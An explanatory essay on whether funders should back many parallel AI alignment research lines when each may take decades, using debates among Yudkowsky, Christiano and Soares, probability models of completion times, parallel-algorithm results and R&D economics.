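# Funding many parallel AI alignment research bets when each line of research takes years

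## The claim that alignment needs serial time, and the reply that many lines can be tried at once

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. The field is young and has no agreed method. Some researchers try to read the internal workings of trained models, some look for ways people could supervise systems that know more than they do, and others study the mathematics of goals and decisions. A line of research is one such approach that a person or group pursues through successive steps.

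Most people who worry about alignment think it must be solved by a deadline, usually the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe. Money can pay for more researchers before then, but hiring does little good if the work needs a lot of serial time, the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps takes however many people are available. One reply is to adopt a parallel strategy, trying several approaches to the same goal at once in the hope that one of them turns out to need less serial time. A funder who does this places many bets, each a decision to fund or staff a line of research without knowing whether it will work.

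Forecasters disagree widely about the deadline. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

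### Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's dissent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the serial argument in 2013 when he asked whether slow economic growth might be good news. He distinguished "Friendly" AI, which would have and keep goals that are good for humanity, from unfriendly AI, which would not. He argued that Friendly AI requires a theory of how a system can keep improving itself while its goals stay fixed. Developing that theory takes mathematical work and insights, which tend to come one after another. Builders of unfriendly AI can combine pieces that many teams make separately, and they probably also gain more from raw computing power. Since growth brings more researchers and computers, he thought it would favour unfriendly AI and make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather live in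 a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035. He was asking whether a decent person should take or pass up chances to help growth, not proposing a campaign against it, which he thought would achieve very little and might be risky.

He only had to show that extra people speed up alignment research less than they speed up the competing work, not that they don't speed it up at all.

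Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought the argument leaned on far too many assumptions at once. He counted five:

- the friendliness or unfriendliness of AI matters more than anything else for future welfare;
- the matter will come to a head quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun;
- the outcome turns mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is in place;
- what makes that theory hard, compared with unfriendly AI, is its serial depth;
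- an extra 1% of economic activity in a year noticeably changes how parallel the work is.

Christiano saw no defence for giving any of these more than even odds, and he gave the whole set less than 1%.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by cutting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes, as a critic could have done with the moon landing. He put odds of 5:1 or 10:1 on the first item in Christiano's list and 10:1 or better on the last, dismissed the one about timing, and merged the two about theory into a single claim at 2:1 to 4:1. Even the lowest of these odds, converted to probabilities and multiplied as though the claims were independent, make the argument slightly more likely right than wrong. He admitted that the merged claim was the main weak point, but said that the opposite view, that friendly AI parallelizes better than unfriendly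 AI, had even less in its favor. Even if he is right, this shows only that alignment parallelizes worse than the rest of AI. A funder also needs to know how much worse, because if the difference is small, there is still plenty for more people to do.

Christiano also doubted the picture of research behind the argument. He suggested that there might be two approaches to AI, one that ends well and one that ends badly, or there might be many, and somebody would have to think ahead to find out which are safe. In most such cases, he wrote, the harm from parallel work disappears, and in some of them parallel work helps. He compared AI to a dam. Engineers should understand a dam before they build it, but nobody supposes that adding people to the project makes understanding less likely because one of them will stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. A weakness of the comparison is that dam builders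 and dam theorists normally work for the same client, whereas a company that builds unsafe AI need not wait for anyone's theory. Another participant thought the distinction between serial and parallel work was overdrawn, because institutions such as peer review already let many people share naturally serial work, and mathematicians have used them to explore new areas quickly.

In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin raised the possibility of a 20% speed-up in all AI work, safety and capabilities alike. Christiano replied that it would not matter much for alignment, since it would mostly bring everything forward together. He did not discuss parallel and serial work in that answer, but it is right only if alignment research speeds up as much as everything else. If some of that research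 must be done in sequence, adding researchers across the field would bring the deadline closer without making that part any faster.

Christiano was also calm because he thought a good outcome did not have to come from theory. In the case he found most appealing, researchers work out on paper how to train an AI to do what people want. But developers might get by without that understanding, by testing systems under stress until something works. Even if such improvisation failed completely, he gave better than a one-in-three chance that things would turn out well, because people might recognise the danger and hold back. On this view, it is less worrying that theory may require a long sequence of steps, since a good outcome may not depend on completing them.

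### Soares's two toy models

In 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, illustrated the serial argument with hypothetical numbers. He was writing against researchers who concede that their work makes AI more capable but say it does good on balance because it helps alignment more. Suppose, he wrote, that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. A team of 180 could finish them in five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people could finish them in ten, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years consist of four chunks that each take 25 years of serial work, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

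Suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away. Researchers who start on all four chunks today will finish with a year to spare. Then someone's work completes all 900 person-years of the parallel research but also brings the AI two years closer. The deadline is now 24 years away, and the serial chunks still take 25. Soares called the two lost years "a death sentence", since the attempt fails even with nine tenths of the research done.

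The arithmetic is right, but the result depends mostly on assuming that a chunk 96% complete is worth nothing and that each chunk's length is fixed to the year. The example also assumes that the four chunks run at the same time. If each depended on the one before, they would take a century, and the project would have had no chance from the start.

Soares said that his real view was more complicated, and he gave a rule of thumb for sorting actual research. Observing how current systems behave is parallel work, because many people can do it at once. Most of the work of understanding the first artificial mind may also be parallel, if tools exist for looking inside it. Work that depends on finding the right concepts is serial. He based this on his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, in which he sees fields often growing up around concepts that are subtly wrong. A new generation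 then learns enough of the machinery to grasp the problem while still young enough to see it afresh. He doubted that anyone gets something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without a researcher withdrawing for some years to rework the ideas. If alignment needs three such generational turnovers, he thought, even a large and well-funded field will struggle to fit them into five years, and 25 years would still be fast.

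One reader objected that all these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are almost uniquely serial among human activities, while engineers speed up a great deal in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because somebody has to invent the framework before many engineers can work on it at once. That sounds plausible, but the argument then depends on how long the invention takes, and the 25 years in the model is an assumption. Another reader argued, more directly about funding, that to favour serial work a funder has to know which problems are serial and which of those matter, and that parallel research may be the way to find out.

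In 2023 Soares wrote that he did not think the leading alignment researchers "stack". Researchers stack, in his usage, if they can join one line of research and shorten its time to completion, so that a team four times the size finishes in about a quarter of the time. He judged that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other. In his view, John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither of them, Adam Shimi's sped up none of the three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlapped with nobody's. As partial exceptions, he noted that Kosoy had found a collaborator with similar views, and that a leading researcher with partners and operational support might go about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, but none had worked.

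Soares attributed this to the breadth of the space of possible approaches, not to bad organisation. He argued that most people cannot make progress in it without an intuition to guide them. People with a promising intuition are rare, and each new one is likely to start in a new direction. He called this "fine and healthy", since many fields have begun that way, and hoped that at least one of the researchers was onto something, but he worried about how long the work would take. He asked the reader to imagine that every leading researcher's line would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The solution would then arrive 30 years after the first of them began, whether one person or a thousand worked on the problem. Soares called this a crappy toy model. Real paths differ in length, he wrote, so each new person shortens the expected time at least a little, though not necessarily by much and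 not in proportion to the number of people.

By Soares's numbers, a 30-year line of research begun in 2023 would end in 2053, after both of the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates. If the work went twice as fast, which he thought possible, it would end in 2038, well before those dates but about a decade too late for the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

The evidence that alignment researchers can't speed each other up by working together is thin. It consists of one well-placed observer's impression of five people and his own failed attempts. Others accepted the observation but explained it differently. Someone with experience of academic research put the odds that two competent researchers see a new problem the same way, and get on well enough to speed each other up, at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Ten newcomers make 45 possible pairs, so at those odds there would probably be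 no match among them. Another reader blamed incentives, saying that academics have to build on earlier work to publish, while people in the alignment community have more fun and gain more reputation by reinventing ideas in their own terms. Others pointed to a lack of good managers. A funder could do something about incentives and management, but very little about how rarely researchers share intuitions.

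Some lines of research have also become more alike. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris about two methods OpenAI was studying: debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and amplification, in which people answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. By 2019 the researchers who had started from one were running experiments that looked more like the other, and he saw a smaller gap than before between long-term safety thinking at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He did not say that this had brought either method nearer completion. Convergence is also a drawback for anyone who wants many bets, because two similar lines amount to less than two separate bets.

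### The reply, and what it takes for granted

In the discussion of Soares's 2023 essay, one reader disputed the assumption that every line takes 30 years. This reader argued that many new lines have a decent chance of succeeding sooner, and that if researchers pursue enough different ones, there is a good chance that at least one succeeds quickly. The same reader would probably favor trying many lines even if researchers could combine their efforts on one. Others argued that because nobody knows which line leads to a solution or how long it would take, it makes sense to split up and explore more lines before pursuing any in depth. Most current lines probably lead nowhere, they added, but researchers can find that out only by trying them. In a related thread, someone proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager,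 guessing that 1% of them would succeed.

None of this contradicts the claim about stacking. Soares was asking whether a newcomer shortens an existing line. His critics were treating the newcomer as one more draw from a pool of unknown lines, and under some assumptions about how finishing times vary, extra draws greatly shorten the expected wait for the first success. Soares didn't advocate a single line either. He thought agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them, deserved far more effort, but he was too pessimistic about it to want humanity to stake everything on it. The remaining disagreement is about how much the lines vary and whether any of them is short enough.

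One supporter of funding many bets in parallel simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few outcomes are far larger than the rest, and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. But the same supporter acknowledged that if every bet needs some minimum time to produce results, adding more bets can't produce them any sooner than that.

For the reply to work, five things have to hold, at least roughly:

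1. Lines differ in length, and some could finish before the deadline.
2. They fail independently of one another.
3. Somebody can tell the lines that are working from the ones that are not.
4. There are people to staff them.
5. One success is enough.

Soares suggested that the first generation of researchers might be unable to see the workable paths, because the intuitions that lead to them come only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts. If so, every current line of research would take too long, for the same reason. This would be a case of correlated failure, the tendency of several approaches to fail under the same conditions. Lines that rest on a shared assumption, and fail together if it is false, form a family. Funding fifty lines in one family is much closer to making one bet than fifty.

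Those who describe the strategy as exploring first and exploiting later also rely on researchers to decide, on incomplete evidence, which lines to continue, drop or put into use. One of them expected interest to move naturally towards the directions that outcompete the rest, which works if researchers can tell which directions those are. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that alignment still lacked a mature method of inquiry that everyone expects to make progress. Without one, a line may become popular without being more promising than the others. One reader compared the approaches to two parties digging a tunnel from opposite sides, and another replied that nobody knew whether the diggers were heading towards each other, running parallel or zigzagging.

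As for staff, Soares thought few people had a promising intuition of their own. One reader who talks to many newcomers disagreed, saying that most had research intuitions but believed they had to fit someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid. The reader feared they were right, unless they had exceptional communication skills or connections. If that is the obstacle, money and encouragement should produce new lines of research, and Refine, an incubator that ran in 2022, tried to do this. A line that takes 30 years also needs mentors to pass it on to students. Automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments on their own, might ease the shortage of people.

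Two readers objected to the idea that one success is enough. The first denied that a line of research "succeeds" at all, arguing that every sound approach makes a good outcome somewhat more likely if engineers apply it. On this view, researchers should strengthen the approaches they have and press AI companies to use them. The second, responding to the 2022 essay, pointed out that a solution would not make all AI safe at once, since other companies and countries would go on training their own models and might ignore it. Someone replied that developers have a reason to choose aligned AI if it costs no more to build than unaligned AI and has any benefit.

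Soares's two models differ on whether one successful line of research is enough. In the second model, the lines are alternatives, so only one has to finish. In the first, the four 25-year chunks are parts of a single solution, and all of them have to be finished. A funder facing the first kind of problem could still back several attempts at each part, but at least one attempt at every part would have to succeed before the deadline, and the solution would be complete only when the slowest part was finished.

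## How the chance of one success in time depends on the number of lines

The proposal to fund a hundred or a thousand small teams, on the guess that 1% of them would succeed, is easy to turn into a probability. Let p be the chance that one line of research produces a solution before the deadline. The line then misses the deadline with probability 1 − p. If n lines all have the same p, and nothing makes them succeed or fail together, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds in time is therefore

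1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each team has a probability p of 1% of producing a solution in time, ten teams have a 10% chance of producing at least one, a hundred have 63%, and a thousand have more than 99.9%. A hundred teams average one success, but their chance is well below 100% because sometimes two or three succeed and sometimes none does. When p is small, reaching a 90% chance takes about 2.3/p teams, or 230 in this case.

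Knowing p is the hard part. It is the share of possible completion times that fall before the deadline, so it depends on the deadline as well as on the research. Two kinds of research can take equally long on average and have very different values of p.

### Four kinds of line that take 30 years on average

Suppose the deadline is ten years away and every line takes 30 years on average.

In Soares's 30-year model, each line of research takes exactly 30 years. No line can finish in ten years, so p, the chance that a given line succeeds in that time, is zero. The chance that all n lines fail, (1 − p)^n, is therefore 1 for any n.

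Now suppose that a line has the same small chance of finishing in any given month, however long it has been running. Completion times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a line is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). After ten years that is e^(−1/3), or 72%, so p is 28%. The average is still 30 years because a few very long times balance the many short ones (one line in twenty takes more than 90 years). The chance that seven lines all miss the deadline is e^(−7/3), a little under 10%, so seven are enough for a 90% chance of success.

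Research more often goes in steps. Suppose a solution takes six steps in sequence, and the time each step takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of five years. The average total is again 30 years. In a decade a line completes two steps on average, and the number it completes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of events that occur at a steady rate. The chance of completing five steps or fewer is e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3 + 4/15), or 98.3%, so p is 1.7%. It is this low because a line finishes in time only if several steps go unusually fast. Fifty lines have a 57% chance of producing a solution in time, and it takes 138 to reach 90%.

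Finally, suppose that no line can finish in less than eight years, perhaps because people have to learn the subject and build tools first, and that the remaining wait is exponential with a mean of 22 years. A line can then succeed only in the last two of the ten years before the deadline. Each line has a 1 − e^(−2/22), or 8.7%, chance of doing so, and it takes 26 lines to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

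| Completion time of a line (mean 30 years) | Chance in ten years, 1 line | 10 lines | 50 lines | Lines needed for 90% | Average wait for the first finish, 10 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough | 30 years |
| Exponential | 28% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 7 | 3 years |
| Six exponential steps of 5 years each | 1.7% | 15% | 57% | 138 | 14.3 years |
| 8-year minimum, then an exponential wait of 22 years | 8.7% | 60% | 99% | 26 | 10.2 years |

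Changing the deadline affects these cases very differently. If it moves from ten years to seven, ten exponential lines still give a 90% chance, but six-step research needs about 720 lines instead of 138 for the same chance, and research with an eight-year minimum has no chance. If the deadline moves from ten years to 15, six-step research needs only 27 lines, so the five extra years replace 111 lines.

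Two distributions of finishing times can have the same mean and standard deviation but give different chances of an early success. In *A sufficient condition for a linear speedup in competitive parallel computing*, Yonezawa (2019) simulated computers that run identical copies of a program and keep the first result. He compared two such distributions of running time. One was uniform, with every time between zero and twice the mean equally likely, and the other was a sum of three exponential steps, whose times cluster around a peak. The first result came sooner with the uniform distribution, because very short times were more common. If lines of research average 30 years, the uniform distribution gives each a 17% chance of finishing within ten, and 13 lines give a 90% chance that at least one does. The three-step distribution gives each line an 8% chance, so 28 lines are needed.

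A funder needs to know how likely a line is to finish unusually early. If the time to success is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 years, a line has a 15% chance of succeeding within ten years. That is about nine times the chance for the six-step research, even though the six-step research takes half as long on average.

### When separate lines are as fast as perfect teamwork

One reader of Soares's essay found it odd that every line should take exactly 30 years and suggested exponentially distributed times instead. With a mean of 30 years, the chance that n independent lines are all unfinished after t years is e^(−nt/30), the same as for a single line with a mean of 30/n years. If research behaves this way, ten researchers working independently can expect the first solution after three years, the same as for a team working ten times as fast as one person, so whether alignment researchers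 stack doesn't affect the expected date.

The result is correct, and Yonezawa proved the same result for computer programs. If running times are exponentially distributed, a hundred copies of a program produce the first answer, on average, a hundred times faster than one copy. But in his simulations the speedup fell to a factor of 15 when the running time was the sum of two exponentially distributed steps, and to less than 8 when it was the sum of three.

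The trouble lies in a property of the exponential distribution called memorylessness. A line that has run for nine years without success is no closer to finishing than one that began this morning. Economists ran into this problem when they modelled races between firms to make a discovery. As Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, pointed out, several well-known models assumed exponential discovery times, and in those models nothing a firm had learned from its earlier research affected its chances. He replaced the constant rate of discovery with

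h = λu + γz^ψ,

where h is the chance of a discovery per unit of time, u is the firm's current effort, z is the knowledge it has accumulated, and λ, γ and ψ set how much each contributes. Setting γ to zero brings back the memoryless race. With γ above zero, past work counts. Doraszelski gave the example of researchers who grow cultures of bacteria. The results of an experiment that starts today arrive only after the culture has had time to grow.

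Other economists divide the race into stages that a firm must complete in order, often with an exponential time for each, as in the six-step case above. A line that has completed three of the six steps then has 15 years to go on average, while a new one has 30. Starting late also lowers the chance of success much more when research goes in steps. With five years left before the deadline, a new exponential line has a 15% chance of success, about half its chance with ten years left. A new six-step line has a chance of about 1 in 1,700, which is 28 times smaller than with ten years left. A funder who expects research to go in steps therefore has to start nearly all the lines at the beginning.

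*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides some evidence on the other side. Bergal collected notable conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when it was solved, if it had been. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the times closely, which means that old conjectures were solved at about the same rate as new ones, even though mathematicians had been building on one another's work. Bergal warned that people may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, and that especially hard ones may be more notable. The figures also measure the time until anyone in the world proved a conjecture by any method, rather than the time a single line of research took, so they already include the effect of parallel search. Nor does a smooth curve for hundreds of different problems show that work on any one of them was memoryless.

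Having many steps reduces the chance of success much less if groups can share their results. Yonezawa described programs that run in phases, where several processors work on the same phase, all of them adopt the first result, and they start the next phase together. Suppose five research groups work through the same six steps in this way. Each step then takes one year on average instead of five, and the chance of completing all six within a decade is 93%. It would take more than 138 groups to match that chance if each kept to its own line. But the groups have to want the same intermediate results, and Soares complained that leading alignment researchers do not.

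A result about computer programs makes the disadvantage of keeping lines separate clearer. *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline* (Lorenz, 2016) studies programs that give up after a fixed time and start again from scratch. Under simple conditions, n of these programs running in parallel until a deadline have the same chance of success as one running n times as long. Fifty separate lines of six steps each, run for ten years, therefore have the same chance of success as a single group that works for 500 years but discards everything it has learned every ten years. That chance is 57%. A group that kept what it learned would almost certainly finish within the 500 years, and would need 30 years on average.

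### What parallel algorithms show about the model

Computer scientists have tested this mathematics because many search programs rely on chance. A Las Vegas algorithm takes a random time to finish, but any answer it gives is correct. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) used the idea of a portfolio from economics to show how to combine several such programs into one that is preferable to any of them alone.

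Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, checked whether the running times of a single program can be used to predict how much sooner the first of many copies will finish. They used three puzzles: filling a large magic square, arranging 700 notes so that no interval between neighbours repeats, and building a Costas array, a grid pattern used in radar and sonar. They ran the program about 650 times on each puzzle, fitted a distribution to the number of steps it took, and calculated the expected speed-up from the formula for the first of n runs to finish. Then they ran up to 256 copies at once to test the predictions.

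On the Costas array, the fastest run took a tiny fraction of the average time, and the times fitted an exponential distribution. The model predicted that 256 copies would be 256 times as fast as one, and they were measured at 290 times as fast. The other two puzzles sped up much less, by 48 times for the notes puzzle against a prediction of 67, and by 45 times for the magic square against a prediction of 40. The model was less accurate with many copies than with few, but it correctly predicted that the Costas array would keep gaining from more copies and that the other two would level off.

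The gain from running more copies of the puzzle with the notes levelled off because each run takes a minimum time. If a search takes at least x₀ and then an exponential wait with mean m, the first of n copies finishes after x₀ + m/n on average. As n grows, this average approaches x₀, so the gain over a single copy can never exceed 1 + m/x₀. For the notes, the shortest observed run was only about 1% of the average, which limited the predicted gain to a factor of 91 for any number of processors. In the research example, with an eight-year minimum and a further wait averaging 22 years, the limit is 3.75. Ten lines reduce the expected time to the first finish from 30 years to 10.2, which is most of the possible gain, and another thousand lines would save only a little over two years more.

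That example also shows why the average is a poor guide when there is a deadline. With ten lines, the average time to the first finish is just over ten years, yet the chance of a finish by the ten-year deadline is 60%, because a few very late first finishes raise the average. Lorenz notes more generally that if a program has to stop at a fixed time, its chance of finishing by then can matter more than its expected running time.

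The best choice of programs can depend on how many run in parallel. Gomes and Selman (2013), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, compared strategies for filling a 20-by-20 grid so that no symbol occurs twice in a row or column, running each strategy 10,000 times. One was better at finding solutions almost immediately, but a second overtook it in longer searches. With two processors, running the second strategy on both gave the lowest average time. With five, a mixture was best on average. With 20, it was best to run the first strategy on every processor, because one of so many attempts was likely to succeed early.

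By analogy, someone who can fund only two lines has reason to prefer dependable ones, while someone who can fund 20 can reasonably choose research that usually takes a long time but occasionally succeeds quickly. If only the deadline matters, the choice doesn't depend on the number of lines, because raising p always raises the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n. But the funder still needs to know which kind of line has the higher p. Gomes and Selman had data from 10,000 runs of each strategy, whereas nobody has yet seen a line of alignment research run to completion. Their programs could also check whether a grid was finished, but a proposed solution to alignment may be wrong without anyone noticing.

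The parallel strategy helps most when some lines are fast and others slow. The reader who thought that many new lines have a decent chance of succeeding sooner than 30 years was in effect describing such a mixture. Suppose the time to success is exponential, with an average of six years for half the lines and 54 for the other half, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The overall average is still 30 years, but a randomly chosen line has a 49% chance of succeeding within ten, and four lines are enough for a 90% chance of at least one success in that time. Yonezawa tried times with this kind of distribution and found that a hundred copies finished 276 times as fast as one, though he cautioned that real programs might not behave this way.

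The shape of the distribution also determines whether to abandon a line that has not yet succeeded. Lorenz cites the rule that a program should be restarted if a new run is expected to take less time than the old run has left. In the mixture of fast and slow lines, a line that is unfinished after ten years is probably slow and has 45 years left on average, so a new line, which is expected to take 30, is better. An exponential line always has an expected 30 years left, so replacing it makes no difference. A six-step line that is unfinished after ten years has about 20 left, and replacing it wastes a decade of work. A funder who wrongly assumes that lines follow the mixture would keep cancelling research that was making ordinary progress.

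### Heavy-tailed payoffs

The supporter of many bets who simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution was arguing about how good the best result is, not when it arrives. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a result is larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible result. A smaller α makes enormous results more common. The best of n draws is typically about as large as the value that a single draw has a 1/n chance of exceeding. Setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/n gives x = m × n^(1/α). The expected maximum grows at the same rate if α is above 1, and is infinite otherwise. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives that the median of the best result is roughly m × (n/ln 2)^(1/α) for large n.

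The supporter's finding that the best result grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws therefore holds only if α is close to 1. With a hundred times as many draws, the best result is about 66 times as large when α is 1.1, 22 times when α is 1.5, and ten times when α is 2.

Estimates of α for research are mostly well above 1. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, settled on about 1.5, but they based it on the box-office revenues of films because they lacked good data on the returns to research. *How Popular is Your Paper?* covers citations to 783,339 scientific papers, and its results imply an α of about 2. For citations to Slovenian research, *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output* (2010) gives values of 1/α between 0.47 and 0.71, depending on the set of publications. At those values, a hundred times as many papers would give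 the most-cited one 9 to 26 times as many citations.

The Pareto distribution may overstate how much the best result improves as lines are added. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) rejects it for the most-cited papers in about half of scientific fields. In *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, Scherer (1996) found that profits from university patents, drugs and high-technology start-ups were closer to a lognormal distribution, whose largest draw eventually grows more slowly than any power of n. Results can still be very unequal. In the data that Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, the top 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. They concluded that a programme often has to support many projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success, and that much of the variability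 remains even with a large number of projects.

A solution to alignment may only have to be good enough, unlike citations and profits, which have no upper limit. If so, heavy tails matter only because they affect each line's chance of reaching that threshold, and the first formula applies again. If the threshold is ten times the smallest possible result, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 28 draws when α is 1.1, 72 when α is 1.5, and 230 when α is 2.

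Time limits the argument further, because only lines that finish before the deadline count as draws. A later result is no use for this purpose, however brilliant. The supporter accepted that a minimum time is still a limit. If each line takes at least eight years and the deadline is in seven, there would be no results to choose from. Slow research has the same problem to a lesser degree. Of a hundred six-step lines, fewer than two on average would finish within ten years, so the funder would pay for a hundred lines and choose the best of about two results.

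### When one success is not enough

So far this section has assumed that one success is enough. Suppose a funder supports 30 lines, each with a 10% chance of succeeding in time. If any one of them would solve the problem, the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. Now suppose a solution needs three parts, such as a way to specify what an AI should do, a way to train it to do that, and a way to check the result, and ten lines work on each. The chance of getting each part is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the chance of getting all three is 0.651^3, or 28%. Raising that to 90% would take 32 lines per part, or 96 in all, compared with 22 if one success were enough.

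This comparison assumes that a part is as hard as a whole solution, which is rather pessimistic. If a complete line has a 10% chance because it must get three equally hard parts right, then each part has a 46% chance, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is about 0.1. Ten complete lines that cannot use one another's work have a 65% chance of producing a solution. If their parts are interchangeable, so that one group's specification works with another's training method, the chance of getting at least one working version of every part is above 99%. Dividing a problem can therefore help or hurt a great deal, depending largely on whether separately developed parts fit together. Soares's doubts about whether leading researchers help one another apply here too, since people who share few concepts are unlikely to produce parts that fit.

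The reader who denied that lines of research succeed at all had a third possibility in mind, in which each approach only improves the odds. A simple version is that every approach, once finished and applied, removes a fraction r of whatever risk remains. If n approaches each have a chance p of being ready in time, and their effects are independent, the expected share of the original risk that is left is

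(1 − pr)^n.

When r is 1, one finished approach removes all the risk, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for the chance that every line fails. With p at 10%, 30 approaches then leave 4% of the risk. If a finished approach removes only half of the remaining risk, the same 30 leave 21%, and if it removes a tenth, they leave 74%.

On this view, a second and third success are still valuable, which is a reason to keep funding several lines after one has worked. But the benefit comes only if developers use several of the results at once. The formula partly supports the reader's advice to strengthen existing approaches. When p and r are both small, doubling r reduces the risk by about as much as doubling the number of lines, and it may be cheaper to make three approaches usable than to start 30 more.

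## What economists and philosophers of science have shown about dividing research effort

A funder who starts 30 lines of research does not have to pay for all of them until the end. The funder can see how each one goes and then put most of the money into whichever looks best. In a 1959 memorandum and a 1961 article, Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out when this approach is worthwhile.

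### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes the example from Nelson's article. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from, but nobody knows which are good. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being shown by the tests to be Type I, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise it is Type II and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once but develops only one further, choosing a Type I design if it has one and a Type II design if it doesn't.

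With one prototype, the average cost in millions of dollars and the average time in months are

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.

With two prototypes, the chance that both are Type II is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the averages are

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8.

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in development, because it makes the Air Force less likely to be left with a Type II design. For n prototypes, the average cost in millions of dollars is 50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6^n, and the average time is 40 + 30 × 0.6^n.

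| Plan | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Cost if each month's delay adds $1 million | Chance of finishing within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 | 40% |
| 2 at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 | 64% |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 | 78% |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 | 87% |
| 5 at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 | 92% |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 | 64% |

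Nelson found that three prototypes are best if a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million. The best number rises slowly as delay becomes more expensive, because each extra prototype helps only if all the others are Type II. A fourth is worth building if a month's delay costs more than about $2.2 million, and a tenth only if it costs more than $81 million.

The last row is Scherer's correction. Nelson had compared one prototype with several built at the same time, and had left out the option of building one, testing it, and building another only if the first turned out to be Type II. If the Air Force tries up to three designs this way and develops the third whatever its type, the average cost is

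10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.24 × 50 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.144 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = 80.4.

That is less than any number of simultaneous prototypes would cost, but the aircraft takes 65.7 months on average. This plan beats two simultaneous prototypes only if each month of delay costs less than about $500,000.

Nelson assumed that every month of delay costs the same amount, whereas with a deadline, delay costs nothing until the deadline passes. With a five-year deadline, trying up to three designs one at a time gives the same 64% chance of success as building two prototypes at once, and costs nearly $8 million less. With a four-year deadline, trying designs one at a time gives only a 40% chance, because only the first can be ready in time, while building two prototypes at once still gives 64%. With a six-year deadline, building two at once is certain to produce an aircraft in time, since even a Type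 II design takes only 70 months. Trying designs one at a time still gives 64%, because a third attempt would take 80 months or more.

### How many paths to start, and when

Every design in Nelson's example eventually flies, but a line of alignment research may fail. Scherer also studied projects that either succeed or fail. He found that it is worth running more of them in parallel when success is more valuable or when each project is less likely to succeed.

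The second finding sounds odd until one works out what an extra project adds. If success is worth V and each project has a chance p, the nth project is worth

V × p × (1 − p)^(n−1),

since it matters only if the other n − 1 fail. Suppose a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of a project. If p is 20%, the 25th project is no longer worth its cost, because one of the others has almost certainly succeeded. The best number is 24. It rises to 77 if p is 5% and to 230 if p is 1%. But if p is below 0.1%, even the first project isn't worth funding. Long odds are therefore a reason to fund more lines only if each line is still worth funding by itself.

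The best number of projects grows much more slowly than V, the value of success. At a 1% chance of success per project, a tenfold increase in V only doubles the best number, from 230 to 459. Someone who thinks solving alignment is worth an almost unlimited sum should fund many lines, but uncertainty about whether it is worth one trillion dollars or ten trillion doesn't change the number very much.

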